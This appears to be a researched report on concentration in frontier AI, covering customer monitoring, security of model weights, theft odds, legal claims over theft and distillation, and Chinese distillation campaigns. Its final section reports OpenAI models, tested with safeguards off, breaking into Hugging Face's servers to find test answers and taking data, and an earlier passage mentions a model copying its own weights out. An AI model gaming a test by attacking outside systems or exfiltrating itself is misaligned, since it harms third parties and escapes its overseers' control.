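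AI companies are collecting more personal information. Anthropic requires public-sector organisations to pass its Cyber Verification Program before they can use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some developers for a government identity document before they can use certain advanced models through its API. Anthropic also stores for 30 days the text that customers exchange with its most capable models. A court can order a company that holds both a customer's identity and their text to link the two.

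| Control | Whom it covers | What somebody records |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on overseas data centres | Companies based in China and other restricted places that rent large amounts of computing | Where the customer is based and how much it rents |
| Anthropic's cyber verification | Organisations that want the strongest hacking model | Who they are and whether they qualify |
| OpenAI's identity check | Developers who want certain advanced models | A government identity document |
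| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Everyone who uses its most capable models | Prompts and answers |
| What Howard feared | Everyone with a capable computer | What the computer is doing |

Nationality checks would make the companies' records more sensitive. Anthropic had no such checks when the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If officials issue such an order again, a company that wants to keep serving Americans will need proof of nationality from all its customers. It would then have a list linking people's citizenship to their questions, which a government could demand for other reasons. With only a few frontier companies, people who didn't want to be on such a list would have few other strong models to use.

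Not all of this monitoring results from concentration. The data-centre rule is aimed at China, and the US government might have imposed it even if fifty American companies had equally good models. Concentration can also reduce the need to watch people, because a few developers are easier to inspect. Publishing a model's weights removes the customer checks and any chance of spotting a dangerous user.

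The controls can also increase concentration. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a person familiar with the company told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, a person familiar with its operations said. Both companies make leading open-weight models, which customers can run without an AI company recording their queries. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the effect will vary, because some Chinese developers already train partly on domestic chips.

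Whether monitoring spreads to ordinary computers, as Howard expected, depends on what governments are trying to control. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and the computing needed for that ability halves every eight months, the rate that Goldstein and Salib cite. Four years later, the same training would take about 156 chips. A government that wanted only to keep its lead at the frontier could go on watching the largest data centres, but stopping that ability from spreading would require watching smaller and smaller groups of machines. After another four years, two or three chips would be enough, and they could be in an ordinary office.

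## Are models harder to steal when few firms hold them?

Monitoring data centres and customers achieves little if somebody copies a leading model's weights and runs them elsewhere. When few firms have such models, a thief has fewer places to try, and each firm can spend more on protection. But each firm is also a more valuable target, and Anthropic does not claim it could stop the best state hackers.

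### What a thief gets

A developer cannot disable a stolen model the way a bank can cancel a stolen card, because the copy never needs to connect to the developer's computers.

The thief also saves the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

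Many of a closed model's safeguards run on the developer's computers, so they aren't stolen along with the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report by the security blog rud.is. Whoever stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the hacking ability that Anthropic restricts to its partners, and could retrain the model to remove any remaining refusals.

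How much a theft would help a rival country is less clear. *Lock Down the Labs*, a Situational Awareness essay on the race to build human-level AI, argues that an adversary could match decades of work by stealing one file. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* is more sceptical, arguing that the thief would get one model but not the ability to build the next, because the weights reveal the architecture but little about how the developer trained the model. The thief would also struggle to sell access openly, because the developer has more chips and could undercut the thief. The developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

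Banerjee adds that frontier weights aren't worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Based on estimates from Raschka and Epoch AI, a thief would gain a lead of about three months in general work, and six to seven months in hacking, over someone who waited and downloaded an open-weight model for free.

An unreleased model would be more worth stealing than a released one. If a laboratory's internal model made its researchers several times as productive, a country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research by a similar amount. Anthropic and OpenAI have talked of holding back more of their best models, which would keep the models from dangerous customers but also give spies more reason to break in.

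### The chance of at least one theft

If n firms each hold a model worth stealing, and each has a chance p of having it stolen in a given year, the chance that none is stolen is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the thefts are unrelated. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One theft is enough for the model to spread, because the thief can pass copies on. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one theft is 27% with three firms and 65% with ten.

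| Yearly chance for each holder | One holder | Three holders | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |

The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. But the table shows how much concentration can help, and when it stops helping. Three holders with a 30% chance of theft each are about as risky as ten with a 10% chance each.

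If hackers make the same number of attempts every year, spread them evenly across firms, and have the same chance of success each time, concentration does not change the overall risk of theft. With ten firms that each have a 10% yearly chance of losing their model, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 65%. If ten firms become three, each faces 3.3 times as many attempts and its yearly risk rises to just under 30%, but the overall risk stays at 65%. Concentration therefore reduces theft only if an attempt on a large firm is less likely to succeed, or if some attackers give up when their usual target disappears. It makes theft more likely if the larger prize attracts new attackers.

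The formula also wrongly assumes that thefts are independent. Laboratories use the same chips, cloud companies and software, so one flaw could expose several of them. If about half of each firm's 10% risk comes from a flaw that would expose every firm at once, the chance of at least one theft falls to 19% with three holders and 45% with ten. The number of firms therefore matters less when more of their risk is shared, though a thief who exploits a shared flaw might also get several models at once.

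Counting firms can also mislead about the risk of theft, because each firm keeps copies of its models in many places. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's models in their clouds, and the Pentagon had copies that Anthropic couldn't access. If each site independently has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 26% for three firms with five sites each, but 18% for ten firms with one site each.

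The risk also grows over time, because nobody can undo a theft. If each holder has a 10% chance of a theft each year, three holders have a 79% chance of at least one within five years. But a model stolen in the first year would be far behind the frontier by the fifth, so a thief would have to keep stealing to keep up.

None of this matters for a model whose developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then get them. At least one firm is more likely to publish if there are ten at the frontier instead of three. Publication makes theft pointless, but it also removes whatever protection the other nine firms were paying for.

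### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report gave laboratories and governments a common vocabulary for discussing security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies. They listed 38 kinds of attack in nine groups, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. Hackers, spies or thieves had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

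The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
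| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as keeping the weights on servers and off laptops. At level 3 a company has to assume that the attacker may work there. Few people can reach the weights, and those who do go through software that lets them use the model without copying it. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the company stores the weights.

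Limiting how fast data can leave a firm's servers slows theft without disrupting normal use, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could send out Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in just over four hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take 18 days, giving the security team much longer to notice.

RAND presented the levels as a starting point for security teams, not as a certificate. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers could do, but much less about what states could do. They did agree that insiders were a serious danger. RAND warned that its estimates might be too low, because many of the experts said most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

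A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes 44 ways the methods developers use to train models can leak and defines a second set of five levels for protecting them. A training trick may fit into one sentence, so limits on outgoing data don't help. Researchers remember it and may give it away at a conference or in a bar. The main defence is to let each person know only part of the whole.

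At the top two levels, that defence might require companies to vet staff to government standards, restrict their travel and limit whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these measures would hinder research more than guarding weights does, and that some of them might need government help.

Stolen methods can be as valuable as stolen weights. Better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much compute as the leaders to train an equally good model. Stealing the newer methods could remove much of that disadvantage.

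Other recent work covers the highest levels of protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes buildings designed only for running models, with strict internal divisions and one-way data links. RAND says they can be built now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a detailed standard for level 5, the top level. Before that, laboratories had a definition of level 5 but little agreement on how to build it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, calls for a national programme to reach that level.

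### How secure are the leading laboratories?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the ratings are right, the two companies can probably keep out ordinary criminals but not a capable intelligence service.

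Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the general picture in their replies, which ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said defending against advanced state attackers would require more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

The ratings also fit what Anthropic had published earlier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard is level 3 on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. According to rud.is, the August 2026 risk report says that the standard is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several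 previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop those attackers. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as gangs, which could be why the assessors put a company with Anthropic's standard slightly below it.

Anthropic expects protecting its models from theft to get harder. Its models run on more and more computers, owned by several providers whose security varies. Better AI strengthens attackers faster than companies can improve their defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies close other routes to their models, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

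The risk report lists ten measures that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six. This is sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but it prevents outsiders from judging how strong the measures are.

Most other laboratories have said less. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 and that the most advanced might be starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that no laboratory had stated its level publicly.

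### Known thefts

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

In both leaks, the company had given copies to outsiders and someone who had one posted it online, without any break-in. That supports judging the risk of theft by the number of copies instead of the number of firms. It also shows that selective access can be risky. Giving a partner an API key, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is much safer than giving it a copy of the model.

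A stolen API key can do harm even if the model's weights are secure. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off that access the same day, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

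Most thefts that have reached the courts concern trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. Both cases involved engineers who had worked at large, well-funded firms.

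Companies don't always disclose thefts of their technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal message forum early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, so outsiders learned of the breach more than a year after it happened.

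These cases are too few to estimate p. Leaks by careless partners and thefts by former employees are also the easiest to detect, because a leaker publishes the file and an employer can check what a former employee copied. A spy who steals a model has every reason to keep quiet. Banerjee also includes the possibility that the thief is the model itself, copying its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026.

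### Does money buy security?

A large firm can pay for protection that a small one could not afford. If level 5 protection cost $500 million a year, it would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 80% of Z.ai's total spending at its early 2025 rate. Large firms can also hire people who have fought state hackers, and they have the best AI models for finding flaws in their own software.

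One poorly secured firm can undo the security efforts of several well-secured ones. If three rich firms each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a year and seven poorer firms each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 14% among the three rich firms and 82% among all ten. This argument for concentration applies only if the poorer firms' models are worth stealing and not already public. Many of the smaller developers close to the frontier publish their weights, which leaves little to steal from them.

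Yet if the Financial Times is right, two of the richest AI companies are still at about level 3, so money can't be the only obstacle. Strict security slows researchers down, and a company that accepts the delay when its rivals don't may fall behind. As with breaches of users' data, a company that weighs only its own losses will also spend too little on security, however rich it is, because the public would suffer most of the harm if a thief used the model to attack hospitals or power stations.

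The most capable states may also find it easier to reach a few rich companies than many modest ones. RAND describes these states' best operations as rare and costly, with teams that study one target and build tools for it. A state with enough such teams for three targets could cover every leading American laboratory today, but only three if there were ten. Criminals, by contrast, tend to look for any company with weak security. Concentration therefore probably protects models better against criminals than against states.

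This difference between criminals and states may not last. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. If so, more attackers could get past the security of a firm at level 3, even if that security stayed the same.

A few firms are easier to inspect than dozens, but assessors need a standard to measure them against. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It proposed one that starts with current good practice and gets stricter in stages. Governments could require their suppliers to meet it, and companies could use it to prove their security to customers and insurers.

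Inspectors and the public also need to hear about security failures. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes any unauthorised copying of a large developer's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody has misused them yet. Requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would reduce secrecy, though it couldn't reveal thefts the companies had missed.

### One government-backed project

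If models are safer with three firms than with ten, they might be safer still with one. Some people have proposed merging the West's leading efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that private companies may be unable to protect very powerful AI, and cites RAND's finding that companies may not be able to prevent theft by a determined state without government help.

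*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that one project would probably have stronger defences because it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, a bigger budget than any of the firms it replaced, and access to the government's best protection.

But a single project would also be the only target worth attacking, and China would have more reason to attack it. The attacks might also come earlier, before the project's defences were finished. If the project had more staff and buildings than all the firms it replaced, spies would have more people to bribe and more buildings to break into, which could cancel out part of the benefit. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would want them more, and it can't tell which effect would be stronger.

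By this formula, three firms that each face a 10% yearly chance of theft have a 27% chance of at least one theft a year between them. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed below 27%. After allowing for better defences, the extra attention it attracts would therefore have to almost triple the risk before merging the firms made theft more likely.

Forethought points out that the US government could help the firms without merging them, either by providing strong security to several projects or by setting high standards and leaving companies to meet them. If that cut each firm's yearly chance of theft from 10% to 3%, the chance of at least one theft among the three would be about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% for a single project. A merged project given the same help would be safer still at 3%, unless attracting all the attackers raised its chance above 9%.

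Forethought also thinks a single well-defended project would probably be better at keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, criminals and small states, because few of them could get in. It thinks a merger is less likely to succeed in keeping the models from China, which has some of the world's best hackers and would gain the most from catching up.

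## What recourse is there after a model is stolen or copied?

A developer that has lost a model can sue whoever took it, ask its government to punish them, or make the next copy harder to get. None of these brings back the lost copy. A thief could also use the model against people outside the company, while the company's rules stop those people from using it to defend themselves.

### Four kinds of legal claim

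American law protects a developer much better against someone who steals its weights than against someone who imitates its answers.

| Law | Someone who stole the weights | Someone who distilled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Doubtful, because an algorithm produced the weights | Very weak, because the answers usually have no human author |
| Trade secrets | Strong | Uncertain, because any customer can see the answers |
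| Contract | Only if the thief had signed an agreement, as staff and partners do | Distilling often breaks the terms of use, but courts may not enforce them |
| Computer access | Strong against outside hackers, weaker against staff | Possible if the distiller used false accounts to get round a ban |

Copyright protects what people create, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that courts may regard the weights as purely functional numbers that nobody can copyright. A thief who also took the developer's program code would probably infringe the copyright in that code, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, which the companies generally don't claim to own. Patents don't help either. The leading laboratories have not even claimed that distillation infringes their patents, according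 to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an analysis published by the legal research group LawAI.

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights much better. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, argues in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* that weights easily qualify. But the protection weakens as copies spread, because somebody who receives a stolen secret is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen. After someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023, Meta could have sued the leaker, but thousands of people might already have had the file.

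Distillers can say that they bought a product and studied it, as any competitor may. The best precedent against them is Compulife v. Newman, decided by a federal appeals court in 2020. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that this could be an improper way to acquire a trade secret, even though anybody could look up a single quote. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software code. The difference matters because enough quotes reproduce an insurance database, while a distiller cannot get the original weights from any number of answers.

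Sokhansanj acknowledged that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers were getting information that ordinary customers can't see, such as a model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described two Chinese companies doing this. If Anthropic can prove it, its trade-secret claim would be stronger than Sokhansanj thought.

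The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim against distillation in most cases (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). But terms of use bind only people who have agreed to them, and a distiller can buy recorded conversations from someone else. Federal copyright law may also override the terms. It leaves most AI-written text free for anyone to use, so a contract that forbids competitors to train on that text looks like an attempt to get a right that copyright law refuses. Henderson and Lemley think terms that restrict competition are even less likely to survive than those that forbid harmful uses. When they wrote, some companies had suspended accounts, but no developer had asked a court for money or an injunction to enforce its terms.

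The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to someone who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights. It may not apply to an engineer whose job includes opening the file. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that liability under the law depends on whether people were allowed to access the information, not on why they accessed it. A developer would have to rely on trade-secret law against that engineer, as prosecutors did against former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

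A distiller with a valid account also has permission to use the service, so breaking the terms of service is usually not hacking. But a company that bans a distiller withdraws that permission. Returning under a false name looks more like the conduct in United States v. Cuomo, where an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials to get records from a state website. Sokhansanj considers this argument the most promising legal route. Henderson and Lemley expected the law to offer limited help, but they wrote before Anthropic described thousands of false accounts.

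### xAI's suit against OpenAI

A company suing over stolen technology needs evidence as well as a good legal theory. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in 2025, and also sued OpenAI, which had tried to recruit him. xAI alleged that, during a recruiting presentation, Li had revealed how it trained its Grok 4 model. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026 without giving xAI another chance to amend its complaint.

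Lin found two faults in xAI's claim, according to Beck Reed Riden. First, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on Li having shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's staff could have taken the label to mean that the recruitment talks were confidential. Second, even if Li had revealed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them, when it needed to show that OpenAI had sought them out, passed them on or used them.

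The ruling is a problem for any developer that suspects a rival of using stolen methods, because the rival usually holds the evidence. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence, and Lin refused, noting that plaintiffs must investigate before they sue. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1.04 million of its legal fees. That sum is small for xAI but could deter a start-up from suing a leading laboratory.

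Apple filed a more detailed complaint against OpenAI on 10 July. It alleges that a former Apple engineer kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. The dispute is about hardware, and Apple has not yet proved its allegations, but they describe the active conduct missing from xAI's suit.

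Distillation may be even harder to prove, because a company accused of training on a rival's answers can say it used them only to check its own model, which also requires many answers. Musk made an unusual admission when he testified in another lawsuit that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. A provider can cut off a customer far more quickly than it can win a lawsuit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn its models from the coding tool Cursor and mentioned Musk's admission in its announcement.

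### What Anthropic says Chinese companies did

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

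Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
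| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, 80% of them by Alibaba. The total is nearly twelve times February's, but part of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba used Claude to write training material for its Qwen models and to help with its AI research. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own, and saved at least some of them for training.

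Those customers were victims too. One was a Chinese technology company whose employee thought DeepSeek was handling internal plans, but DeepSeek sent them on to Claude. Customers in this position can't object until they know what happened, and they may find out only if Anthropic tells them.

Anthropic uses internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms to attribute the campaigns to particular companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic gains if governments act against its competitors. But the American government has made similar accusations. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely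 with Chinese government awareness" and that distillation was the core of their strategy for developing AI.

It is less certain how much distillation helped than whether it happened. Sokhansanj noted that DeepSeek made one of China's best models with far fewer exchanges than MiniMax, which suggests that distillation may contribute little. But DeepSeek's July total of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that argument. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation has spread from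 universities into ordinary industry.

### Denials and sanctions

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the American agencies' accusations (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. China's commerce ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to suppress Chinese AI companies (The Insider, *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*).

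Some independent researchers were also sceptical of the White House's allegation in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to make Kimi K3. Those quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. They commented before the agencies' September report, which repeated the claim about Fable.

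US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on 23 July to sanction firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property and to put them on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators that month. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

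Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains why sanctions might work better than lawsuits. An indictment is hard to enforce against someone in China, but to put a company on the Entity List, the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. The article proposes starting with that list, then restricting the companies' access to American cloud computing, and cutting them off from the American financial system only if they continue. At each stage, the government would tell the companies how to get the penalties lifted.

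Z.ai's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List may not be enough. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Since then it has released several strong models and, by Anthropic's account, distilled Claude. The listing was not a punishment for distillation, so Z.ai could not have escaped it by stopping, but the case shows that a listed company can keep using American models through resellers. Just Security warns that listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process.

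### Technical countermeasures

AI companies have had more success making their models harder to distil. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence in October suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company also bans accounts that its software links to distillation, shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity.

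If Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day fell by 90%, the company could still collect 13 million in under three months, as many as Anthropic accused MiniMax of generating in February. If it fell by 99%, that would take more than two years, by which time the answers would be badly out of date. Anthropic's estimate also excludes any distillers it has not detected.

These measures seem to have slowed at least one Chinese developer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that more effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, citing a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. This is one anonymous account, and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets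 that model match others about three or four times its size.

A distiller blocked by one company can move to another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking ability because of the model's safeguards, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought had weaker safeguards. The agencies therefore urged companies to share information about distillers with each other. This is easier when there are few leading companies, but they are direct competitors, and sharing information about which customers to refuse could break antitrust law. Sokhansanj suggests a narrow legal exemption for sharing information about fraudulent accounts.

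The agencies also advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A legitimate customer who sends many similar requests, such as a researcher testing a model's accuracy, could get worse answers by mistake and never find out. A customer whose account was wrongly closed would at least know and could complain.

### The companies' own training data

Many people found the AI companies' complaints hypocritical. After Anthropic's February accusation, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Mishcon de Reya similarly noted that developers sued for allegedly training on pirated books were objecting to others using their output without permission.

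Authors have had some success in court, though mainly over how companies got their books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement equaled about a third of Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue, but less than a tenth of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

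In June 2025, judges in separate cases ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. They relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Tishler describes a later experiment that may weaken that defence. Researchers at three American universities trained commercial models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books left out of that training. The models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books. News publishers are still waiting for a ruling on similar claims against OpenAI.

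Just Security replies that distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, whereas authors can sue American AI companies in American courts. It adds that the government has its own reason to act, because Chinese laboratories' models can reach the Chinese army regardless of how American companies got their data. This is a good argument for sanctions but a much weaker one for giving AI companies ownership of their models' answers. Sokhansanj warns that letting developers learn from everybody else while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate AI further.

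If courts strictly enforced terms of service against distillers, website owners could use the same rulings against AI companies, because many websites' terms forbid automated copying. Authors got a settlement because they owned copyrights and could sue an American defendant, but a developer whose model has been distilled in China usually has neither advantage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Howard warned in 2023 that if only a few companies and the people who stole from them had the most capable models, nobody else could defend themselves. An attack in July 2026 tested part of that claim, although nobody had stolen a model.

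The model-sharing site Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems over a weekend, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also obtained passwords or keys and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

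OpenAI had received warnings weeks earlier. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month before that, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two companies spoke. Mishcon de Reya estimates that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

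Hugging Face used AI to spot the attack, then tried to investigate it with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send stolen passwords and keys to another company.

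Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had a programme that gave approved security teams fuller access, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, therefore slightly overstated the problem when she said that no leading provider offered a verified way for people responding to an attack to get past the safeguards, as reported in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. But a company under attack needs that access within hours, so approval has to come beforehand.

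The attack therefore only partly supports Howard's argument. Safeguards blocked the victim while the attacker had none, and an open-weight model solved the problem. But the attacker was a closed laboratory that had turned off its own safeguards, so the attack shows the danger of a few companies holding powerful models even when nobody steals them. Hugging Face also had powerful computers and experts who knew how to use an open model, and a small hospital would probably have neither. And a model months behind the frontier was good enough for the investigation.

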